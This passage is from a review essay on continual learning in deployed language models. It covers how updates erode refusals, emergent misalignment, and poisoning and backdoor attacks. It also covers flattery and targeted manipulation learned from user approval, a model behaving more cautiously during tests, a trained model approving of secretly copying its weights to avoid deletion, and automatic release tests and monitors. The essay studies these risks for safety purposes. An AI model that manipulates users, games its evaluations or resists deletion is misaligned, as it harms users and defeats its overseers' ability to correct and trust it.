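These accounts give much more detail on how the systems learn than on how much help they need. Jackson and colleagues describe two changes to Composer's reward, but not the total number of interventions or the hours they took. Azagirre and colleagues mention tuning but don't quantify it. None of the five accounts states how long its system ran without a repair, or how performance changed while staff were not allowed to intervene.

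There is also little evidence about retention. Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint for regressions but hasn't published how the scores change over successive updates. Keeta tests CARE-31B only under the company's current procedures. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss forgetting, and they haven't tested whether the model would still follow an older procedure if given one. They also don't report how its coding, mathematics or general knowledge changed, which may not matter to Keeta but would matter to anyone hoping to apply the method to a general assistant.

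The human work that goes into a deployed system can be counted. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant that has run on a Bosch production line for eight months. It learns by adding to a graph of linked facts, and the feedback loop the paper describes doesn't change a model's weights. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers for review, and maintenance experts confirmed that 400 were wrong. Cursor could publish a similar count for Composer, covering every change to its data, reward and releases.

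Studies of recorded data can't fill this gap. Researchers have tested continual learning on maintenance data from a Bosch factory, but retrospectively, not in a live deployment. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) also used recorded data. It trained a model on vehicle repair records from 2013 to 2020, updated it on records from January to April 2021 and tested it on the following four months. The model's accuracy at predicting how long repairs would take rose from 19.55% to 34.08%.

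Newer data helped, but the researchers chose when to update the model and how fast it should learn. The repairs had already happened, so the model's predictions couldn't change what mechanics did or what data it saw next. In a live system they can, and that feedback is one of the main reasons such a system can go wrong.

A business has little reason to keep its engineers away from a profitable product for a year just to test how it runs without them, so the companies' silence doesn't mean that their systems work badly.

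### Is any general-purpose model learning from use?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model that learns continuously from its users by updating its weights. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a company could run one without saying so. The self-editing model that Fan and colleagues described in November was an experiment and had no customers. CARE-31B began as a general-purpose model but now does one job, and a person approves each version.

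A general assistant would be harder to run this way, because few of its tasks have results as easy to check as whether an edit stays in the codebase. For the other tasks, the developer would have to rely largely on users' approval, and training on approval can teach a model to flatter. The developer would probably also need many different rewards, and Composer's staff had to fix theirs twice even though it covered only coding.

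## How does learning in use change a model's behaviour and safety?

An update that teaches a coding assistant to use a new library can also make it more likely to write malware or less likely to admit a mistake. Developers teach refusals and honesty with the same kinds of training they use for everything else, and that training changes the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". If task A in the two-weight model had been refusing dangerous requests, training on task B would have damaged it too, and the loss on task B would not have shown the damage.

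### How harmless training weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of the safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it also made models answer more harmful requests, though the damage was smaller.

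Newer models have the same weakness. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of training examples strongly affected how often the model answered harmful requests. Bach and colleagues measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly that example would change the weights. Qwen answered 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, and 5.8% after training on the 20% closest to the median. The examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers. Asked when a bridge opened, the model might normally write three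 helpful sentences, while the example contains only "1937". That answer is safe, but the model has to change a lot to produce it.

Bach and colleagues think that training on large-gradient examples pulls the model back towards its state before safety training. Safety training uses far less text than pre-training, so large updates may return the model to its earlier behaviour. Consistent with this, the model's predictions after training on these examples were closer to those of the pre-trained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. However, the gradients from these examples pointed only slightly more towards the pre-trained weights than other gradients did, so the explanation remains tentative.

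Some evidence suggests that a model stays safe within a certain region of possible weights and becomes unsafe abruptly at the edge. If that is right, months of good safety scores wouldn't show how close an assistant's weights were to the edge.

Damage can also build up over several tasks. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training on one new task after another eroded both safety and the ability to follow instructions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German news summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Both models ended up answering more harmful requests than before, and the size of the increase depended largely on which task came last. The safety of a deployed assistant might similarly depend on what its users had recently asked for.

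Some of this loss is easy to repair because, as Zheng and colleagues found, fine-tuning can hide refusals without erasing them. But a person or an automatic test has to detect that the refusals have gone. Safety instilled by newer methods doesn't necessarily last longer. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the safety instilled by its method did not survive fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when all were harmless.

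### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Besides causing a model to lose its refusals, a familiar kind of forgetting, fine-tuning can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

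*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the flaws as educational. The effect therefore seems to depend on examples that show an assistant quietly harming the person it is supposed to help, not on flawed code alone. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

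It's unclear how often this would happen to a deployed assistant. Programmers accept insecure suggestions, but these would be mixed with good ones, and most would look like honest mistakes. An operator could try to filter out the bad examples, but according to a paper quoted in Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), removing suspicious data may not prevent such broad changes. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) and Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) also found that harmless-looking training data can do damage.

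The side effects are sometimes just odd. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. An engineer who notices this can fix the reward, but an unattended system would need a test that happened to cover goblins.

Learning a fact can also lead a model to apply it where it doesn't belong, as *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* showed using 1,320 varied texts. After learning `audit_write`, for example, the coding assistant might suggest it in a project that has no such function. Two changes to training, one to the text and one to the weight updates, reduced this effect by 50–95%.

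A fact can also bear on how a model ought to behave. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents. The documents reported that a research consortium in 2027 had found certain advanced AI systems to be moral persons. When asked about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the trained model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. Putting a summary of the invented report in the context window had an even larger effect, so freezing the weights wouldn't prevent this kind of change.

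In longer conversations, the trained model's behaviour depended heavily on the subject. When an auditor asked about the welfare of AI systems, the model called itself a moral person, although the consortium had supposedly tested other models. In at least one conversation, it approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, including one in which it faced shutdown, it behaved much like the original model. Each scenario was run only four or five times per model, so these tests could have missed small differences. A safety test based on ordinary office work would probably not have detected the change.

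An agent can also pick up bad habits from its own successes. Shao, Ren and colleagues found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) that safety declined both in models that trained on material they had generated themselves and in agents that only stored memories. In one example, a customer-service agent learns from past ratings that refunds please customers, and starts giving refunds to people who haven't asked for one.

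### What users reward

Refunds are one case of a general problem with learning from approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how such learning could make a model less likely to refuse requests. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot refuses a request, and the user objects that the code is for a security test. Most users who object are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that it should usually give in.

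Rewarding user approval makes this worse because attackers also approve of answers that give them what they want. Suppose users approve of 90% of answers that comply with a borderline request and 10% of refusals. If approval earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, complying earns 0.9 on average and refusing earns 0.1. These averages could be the same even if half the people asking were criminals, because the people they harm don't rate the answers.

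The best-known case of users' approval changing a widely used model is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests and in trials with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off.

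This was an ordinary release, not continual learning, and people reversed it within days. Nothing in the same votes would have led an unattended system to stop training on them. Cursor's staff likewise had to step in when Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking questions.

Flattery affects nearly everyone who uses the model, so users soon complain. A habit that appeared with only a few users would be harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of that 2%.

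Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about real people, but the same incentive exists wherever a model can detect which users will reward which behaviour.

Approval can also strengthen a trait over many rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, emotional tone, then trained them repeatedly on their own output. When each round started from the original weights and trained the model only to imitate the previous model's answers, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. One trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. When the training data were free-form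 documents instead of conversations, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.

Direct preference optimisation gave different results. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, as if users always liked the newer version better. When the weights carried over from round to round, the optimism and mystical tone grew reliably, and in some runs became extreme. When each round started from the original weights, this growth mostly disappeared.

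Changes in behaviour can compound when each round of training starts from the weights the last round produced. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of a model's answers and each round doubles its odds. After five rounds, the trait would appear in 78% of answers if the weights carried over, but in 18% if every round started from the original model.

Extreme traits often came with worse writing, such as very short, repetitive sentences, and Roe and colleagues see this as a natural brake. It wasn't dependable, because in most of the runs where optimism grew, the answers stayed coherent and would have passed a check on writing quality.

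### Deliberate steering

Anyone who can influence what a model learns from can try to steer it. The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users. Many of Tay's worst messages came from users who told it to repeat their words, although people often describe it as having learned racism from the public. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a technical account of whether the conversations changed the underlying model, so Tay is weak evidence about learning through weight changes.

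Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden behaviour in language models during pre-training. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data.

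A large volume of honest data might not protect a popular assistant from this kind of attack. If the assistant receives 10,000 corrections a day, 250 malicious ones make up 2.5% of one day's data but less than 0.01% of a year's, and the extra honest data might not weaken their effect. However, the planted behaviour was simple, since the model only had to produce gibberish in response to a certain phrase. More complicated behaviour might take more examples.

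An attacker may be able to corrupt a model without supplying documents. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) showed that one user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could plant false information in a model that later trained on those votes. The planted material, which included invented financial news and insecure code, then affected other users.

A model trained on a falsehood can keep repeating it even when challenged. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes using invented documents to train false facts into models, then having another model argue against those facts. Models that had only read the false fact in a prompt often gave it up, but the trained ones mostly kept it. One still gave the baking temperature for cakes as 450°F, instead of 350°F, after writing nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Operators therefore can't rely on a model's reasoning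 to correct something false it has learned.

Gradual attacks are also harder to screen. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training begins, but a model that learns in use might receive the same material one conversation at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of chemistry lessons that each look harmless but together shift what the model will refuse.

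### Could a model's values change?

Some researchers worry that a model that learns for months could come to pursue different goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series about learning agents, describes three ways this might happen. Its argument is about future systems, and most of it hasn't been tested.

The most straightforward mechanism is uncurated experience. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this with people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time. GPT-4o's flattery and the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment make it plausible that such rewards can make a model behave worse, although worse behaviour doesn't show that the model's goals have changed.

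Reflection could also change a model's values, though this is more speculative. If a customer asks for a misleading advert, an agent that has learned to be both helpful and honest might decide that one goal generally outranks the other. An agent that keeps learning could retain that conclusion and apply it everywhere. Richard Ngo calls the replacement of many particular values with a few broader ones "value systematization". People do this too, for example when someone with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian and comes to care mainly about total welfare. The new principle may be an improvement, but it can also lead to conclusions that the original intuitions would have ruled out.

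Values might also spread between copies of a model through shared notes or shared weight updates. Only copies that wanted to influence later copies would have a reason to leave them messages or training data, so that desire could become more common over time. According to the essay, some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post text online that recreates them.

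Researchers disagree about how likely reflection is to change a model's values. An agent may think hard about how to reach its goals without questioning the goals themselves, and the effects of good initial training may survive any reflection that occurs. A companion essay, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, sets out these objections and proposes experiments that could help settle the question. In one, researchers would give a model two goals that apply in different situations, then put it in a situation where the goals conflict and observe how it behaves afterwards. Until researchers run such experiments over many updates, the case for value change through reflection rests mostly on analogy with people.

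### Can training protect safety while a model learns?

One precaution is to limit how far the model can move from the tested version. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests switching back to the pre-release model whenever the learning model's answers diverge too far, but it reports no trial of this. Bach and colleagues tested a softer limit, a penalty on KL divergence from the safety-trained model, but it made little difference in any of their three models.

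Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had more success by concentrating on safety prompts. They mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 examples for each new task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The model learned either to copy the stored answers or, in another version, to match the probabilities the original model gave to those answers.

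Copying lowered Mistral's rate of harmful answers to 51 percentage points below its starting level, but refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose by 53 points on a difficult test. Matching the original model's probabilities had much smaller effects, with 5 points fewer harmful answers and 5 points more needless refusals. Combining the two methods led to fewer needless refusals than copying alone, though on Mistral it also reduced harmful answers by less.

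Scores on the new tasks stayed similar throughout, so they wouldn't have shown how reluctant to help the model had become. Matching the original model also preserves its faults. The rate at which Mistral answered harmful requests fell by 51 points, so it must have answered more than half of them before training.

Developers could also repeat the model's character training, which teaches it to follow a written set of principles. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of this training before each daily update. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well character training holds up when later reinforcement learning rewards the opposite behaviour. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering one class of harmful requests.

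After 60 steps, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models with character training. By step 120, the two rates were about the same. When Khursheed and colleagues continued to reward the principles on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%. Repeated character training therefore slowed the change but didn't stop it.

Character training also had an unwelcome effect on the models' reasoning. Before giving a harmful answer, the character-trained models argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for instance because the item in question was only a small weapon. The ordinary model did this 34% of the time. The test was severe because the reward directly opposed the principles. Character training might do better against the weaker pressures of ordinary use, and some of its benefits survived even this test. For example,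 the models' tendency to lie barely rose.

Other methods change which examples the model learns from or limit how its weights can change. Bach and colleagues' method trains only on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. It needs no stored safety examples, but it requires 51% more computation. It could also discard the examples that matter most. For instance, a correction from `log_event` to `audit_write` may well have a large gradient because the model assigns the old name a high probability.

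Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, constrain the weights and the network's internal signals together. They start from an approximation of how the output of one layer changes during training:

change in output ≈ slope × (W₀ · Δh + ΔW · h₀)

W₀ and h₀ are the layer's original weights and incoming signal, ΔW and Δh are the changes in each, and the slope depends on the type of unit. Suppose W₀ is 2 and h₀ is 3, which gives a product of 6. If a method freezes this weight but training elsewhere in the network reduces the signal to 1, the product falls to 2. If the signal stays at 3 but the weight falls to 1, the product falls to 3. A refusal can therefore still disappear if a method holds only the weight or only the signal steady.

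One method blocks weight changes that would alter the model's response to a set of harmful prompts, and penalises changes to the internal features linked to refusal. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar restriction, but to protect general abilities during safety training.

The table compares methods with ordinary fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues used a different safety test, so their row isn't directly comparable with the others.

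| Method | Model | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Harmful answers with the method (%) | Training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 33.5 | Four tasks in turn |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 17.4 | Four tasks in turn |
| New adapters at right angles to earlier ones (O-LoRA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 16.5 | Four tasks in turn |
| Selecting examples by gradient | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 10.2 | Four tasks in turn |
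| Constraining weights and internal signals | Llama-2-7B | 52.5 | 10.8 | One task at a time |

Both new methods achieved these improvements while keeping performance on the new tasks close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. But even with the best method, the model answered an average of 10.2% of the harmful requests over the four stages of training, nearly five times the 2.1% it answered before training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method averaged 18.3%, compared with 3.2% before training. With Peng and colleagues' method, the share of harmful answers grew from 35% to 68% as they raised the learning rate.

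Safety might be easier to restore if it is kept in a separate part of the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests dividing a model into stable and changeable components, and two recent methods do something similar. *TRACE* (2026) trains a safety patch by repeatedly simulating harmful fine-tuning and adjusting the patch to undo the damage. *SafeGene* (2026) builds a reusable safety adapter for models that receive repeated updates. The adapter reduced harmful answers across several families of models while maintaining accuracy on their tasks. It still needs light recalibration for each model, which an unattended system would have to do itself.

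No published test of these protective methods appears to cover nearly as many updates as a deployed assistant would receive. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stopped after three tasks and Bach and colleagues after four. Roe and colleagues ran 20 rounds, but those rounds restarted from the original weights. A model can also pass its safety tests and still become unsafe after one harmless update (*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, 2026).

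Even a small loss of refusals per update could add up. Suppose each update removes 0.1% of the refusals that remain, and nothing restores them. A test before and after a single update would hardly detect the difference, but after 1,000 updates only 37% of the original refusals would be left. At Composer's fastest pace of one update every five hours, 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

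## Can automatic tests decide which updates are safe to release?

Automatic tests can block many bad updates, but no existing method can guarantee that a model will stay safe through thousands of updates. A program could replace the person who approves updates. It would test each updated model, release it to users if it passes, and roll back to an earlier checkpoint if problems appear later. Cursor already runs each version of Composer through several test suites, but its staff also monitor the model. Without staff, nobody would catch the tests' mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter when a model updates every few hours.

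### Thousands of chances to be wrong

At Composer's fastest pace, a model would get about 1,750 updates a year. Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and passing the test anyway. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one harmful release in a year is

1 − 0.999^1,750 ≈ 83%

To bring this down to 5%, the chance for each update would have to fall to about 0.003%, or one in 34,000.

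It would be hard to show that a test is this reliable. If 1% of updates are harmful, the original 0.1% corresponds to a test that misses one harmful update in ten, while the stricter target allows it to miss only about one in 340. To show with 95% confidence that a test meets the stricter target, developers would have to run it on about 1,000 harmful updates, and it would have to catch every one. Those updates would also have to resemble the harmful updates that will occur in deployment, and nobody can know in advance whether they will.

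The problem grows if every customer has separate weights. With ten thousand customers and one update per customer each day, a 0.1% chance of releasing a harmful update means about ten harmful releases a day. A stricter test would let fewer through, but it would also reject more good updates and discard what the model learned from them.

Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use, but only once something has detected the harm. If the coding assistant starts writing code that doesn't run, users will complain within the hour. If it starts leaving a subtle security flaw in working code, nobody may notice for months, and restoring the old checkpoint would then discard months of useful learning. Rollback also can't undo what the assistant has already done, such as deleting a database.

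### Small declines that add up

Small drops in quality can also add up over many releases, even when each one passes the tests. Test scores are noisy, so a practical rule has to accept updates that score slightly lower than the current version. If each update may score one point lower than the version before it, 20 updates can lower the score by 20 points.

Some drug trials are designed to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the drugs can gradually get worse. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software that updates automatically.

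They simulated several approval policies that evaluated models on sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose. In one simulation, every proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

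The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end of each simulation.

| Approval policy | Steadily worsening proposals (%) | Proposals that rise and fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 |

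Comparing each update with the latest version allowed small losses to build up, a problem called bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by seven points over about nine approvals. Comparing updates with the original version prevented this but allowed later gains to be lost. In the second simulation the original was poor, so an update could beat it and still be worse than the model in use. To address both problems, Feng and colleagues required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

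Every statistical comparison has some chance of approving a bad update, and the policy's error budget limits the sum of those chances over repeated updates. In the simulations, the budget capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of about 15 updates. At Composer's fastest pace, 15 updates take about three days, so the same budget would allow up to 23 bad approvals a year.

Spreading the budget of 0.2 over a whole year would leave each update with an error chance of about 0.011%, and a test that strict needs a lot of data. Suppose two versions are equally good overall but give different results on 10% of test cases. A test with the usual 5% error chance needs about 6,200 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. With an error chance of 0.011%, it needs about 20,500. If every update needs fresh cases, that comes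 to 36 million cases a year, all with trusted grades.

Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle updates in between. That would be far less work than approving every update, but people would still have to maintain the system.

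Their error guarantees also depend on conditions staying much the same. In a simulation where which of two models was better kept changing, their policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looked for policies that limit errors as the data change. For the coding assistant, the original version used as the reference can itself become outdated, since it still suggests `log_event`.

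*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent release system for medical software that also uses a fixed reference. The researchers tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The first version, which served as the reference, had a sensitivity of 72.3%. A later version, trained on data deliberately contaminated with records from another hospital, had a sensitivity of 70.2%. This was above the required minimum of 66%, but the drop of 2.1 points exceeded the 1.5 allowed. The system therefore sent the update to clinicians for review, as it does with cases that are not clear enough to approve or reject automatically.

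In other fields, researchers don't always compare updates with the starting version. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating self-driving systems, examined three earlier driving benchmarks and found that none scored updates against the starting checkpoint. None repeated training with a different random seed either, so researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of update order from chance variation in training.

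### Tests that wear out

Reusing the same test cases would avoid having to collect millions of new ones, but a test becomes less informative each time a system uses it to choose between updates. If 1,000 candidate updates all had a true success rate of 80% but succeeded on different questions, the best scorer on a fixed test of 1,000 questions would probably get about 84% by luck alone. A system that kept that update would record a gain of about four points, even though its true success rate was still 80%.

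This can happen even if the model never trains on the test questions, because choosing updates by their scores also fits the model to the test. Feng and colleagues avoided this by using only data collected after each update was proposed. They also pointed to methods from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models to the same test. These methods limit how much each result reveals about the test data, but they can't evaluate an update that relies on information missing from the old data. For example, an old coding test has no questions about a library released last week.

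A model that keeps learning could also come to behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a version of its hypothetical CodeBot that learns to recognise the formal wording and systematic probing typical of safety tests, and then behaves more cautiously during tests than with users. Testing the model more often could make this worse if it also learns from the test conversations.

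Even an accurate test result goes out of date if the model keeps learning. The same essay says that a safety evaluation of such a model has a "half-life", because each interaction may move the model further from the version that was evaluated. It recommends that evaluators state how long their results should remain valid and what would trigger a new evaluation. To do this, they need to predict how much a model can change between tests, and in the worst case a single update can invalidate a result.

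### One harmless update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that passing a black-box test cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after its next update. Black-box tests examine only a model's answers, not its weights.

For example, a network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input x by both, so its output is a·b·x. In one copy, a and b are both 1, while in another, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both copies output exactly x for every input, so no set of test inputs could tell them apart.

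Now train each copy for one step on the input 1 with the target 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The step adds 0.01·b to a and 0.01·a to b:

| Copy | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unbalanced | 10 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

The balanced copy moves slightly towards the target, while the unbalanced one overshoots it badly.

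The proof applies the same trick to whole layers, multiplying one grid of weights by a matrix A and the next by the inverse of A. The two changes cancel, so every answer stays the same, but the gradients change. If the network has enough internal units, someone can choose A so that a single training step on a harmless batch makes the network give a particular forbidden answer to an unrelated question. A layer with h units can hide up to h − 1 such answers, so larger networks can hide more.

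The researchers then built language models with this weakness. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights and badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They also applied the same update to the ordinary versions of these models.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests before (%) | After (%) | Trivia questions answered correctly before (%) | After (%) |
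|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 97.3 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Fragile Llama-3.2-3B | 95.4 | 8.5 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Ordinary Mistral-7B | 85.2 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Fragile Mistral-7B | 94.8 | 4.4 | 61.4 | 12.6 |

The trivia scores fell because the researchers had trained the fragile models to become dishonest after the update. In a separate privacy test, fragile models withheld facts about invented authors before the update and revealed them afterwards.

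The failure depended on the update. After the fragile Llama model trained on another collection of general instructions, only 22.3% of its responses to the harmful requests were safe, compared with 92.3% after it trained on school mathematics. The researchers also failed to build a working fragile model for a learning rate one-tenth as large. Where the method worked, however, the failure could persist through hundreds of update steps.

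These models show only that the weakness is possible. The researchers built it in deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training often produces it. The ordinary models in their experiment changed little.

A release test could have caught these failures, because it runs after the update, when the fragile models were already giving harmful answers. The danger is greater if an operator tests only every tenth update to save money. Rollback wouldn't remove the weakness. The restored checkpoint would pass its test again and could fail again after the next update. Before accepting a checkpoint, a system could apply trial updates to copies of it, but this works only if the trials resemble the real updates. A trial with school mathematics would have missed most of the problem in the fragile Llama model.

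### Monitoring a model in use

A monitor can track how often a model makes mistakes after release, but checking an ordinary statistical test again and again produces false alarms. With a 5% error rate, a single check of a healthy model has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and every further check adds another chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with confidence bounds that remain valid however often someone looks at them. Their monitor raises an alarm when

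lower bound on errors in use > upper bound on errors before release + tolerance

For example, a model might make errors on 10% of 1,000 test cases before release. Adding a margin of 2.5 percentage points for uncertainty gives an upper bound of 12.5% on its error rate. If the operator tolerates a further five points, the monitor raises an alarm once the evidence shows an error rate above 17.5%. The operator can limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the entire time the monitor runs.

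The method also raises no alarm over harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on images of handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, even though people would find those images easy to read.

But the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing all harm. A release policy should instead reject an update unless there is good evidence that the update is acceptable, as Feng and colleagues' policies do.

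A long good record can also hide a recent decline, because the monitor uses the average error rate since it started. If the model in the example had an error rate of 10% for 300 days and then jumped to 30%, the average would take another 180 days to reach 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to detect such changes sooner by starting a new test at every point in time. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to detect harm quickly while limiting false alarms.

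A more basic difficulty for unattended learning is that Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor needs labels, the right answers for at least some cases, though they can arrive late. If the coding assistant's code fails to run, that shows up quickly, but a security flaw may take months to surface. Checking whether the assistant still refuses dangerous requests requires a person or a program to judge its answers. Their theory also describes a fixed model in a changing world, with cases that don't influence one another. An assistant that learns changes over time, and its suggestions affect what its users ask next.

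Monitors that need no labels check whether the inputs have changed. Afdideh and colleagues tested one that compared batches of patient records from two hospitals. With 25 patients in a batch, it had an 82% chance of scoring a batch from the other hospital as more unusual than one from the original hospital. With 100 or more, it ranked them correctly every time. But this kind of monitor can't detect a change in the right answer when the inputs look the same. For example, if a team replaced `log_event` with `audit_write`, programmers' requests for logging code might look the same as before, and the monitor would miss the change.

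### Limits on drift and checks inside the model

Another option is to limit how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that crossing such a limit should automatically trigger a new evaluation. But it is hard to choose what to measure. In the example with two weights, the unbalanced copy's output doubled although neither weight moved by more than 0.1, so a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Comparing the old and new versions' answers is more relevant, but it covers only the questions asked.

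If the limit is on distance from the original model, a system that keeps learning will eventually reach it and have to stop or get a new evaluation. Measuring from the latest approved version instead allows the same gradual decline as bio-creep.

Checks on a model's internal mechanisms might avoid some of these problems. In the initiative's hypothetical example, researchers have identified 50 internal features that produce refusals. A program could check those features after every update, which would take much less computation than trying thousands of dangerous requests. It might also detect damage before the model's answers changed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gives another reason to check the internals, since two models with identical answers can have very different weights.

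This approach isn't ready, because current methods for finding such features describe a model at one moment, and no mature tools exist for following a feature through a million updates. In January 2026, the initiative said that its proposed drift limits, update logs and continuous certification were not yet fully developed.

### Testing the whole course of learning

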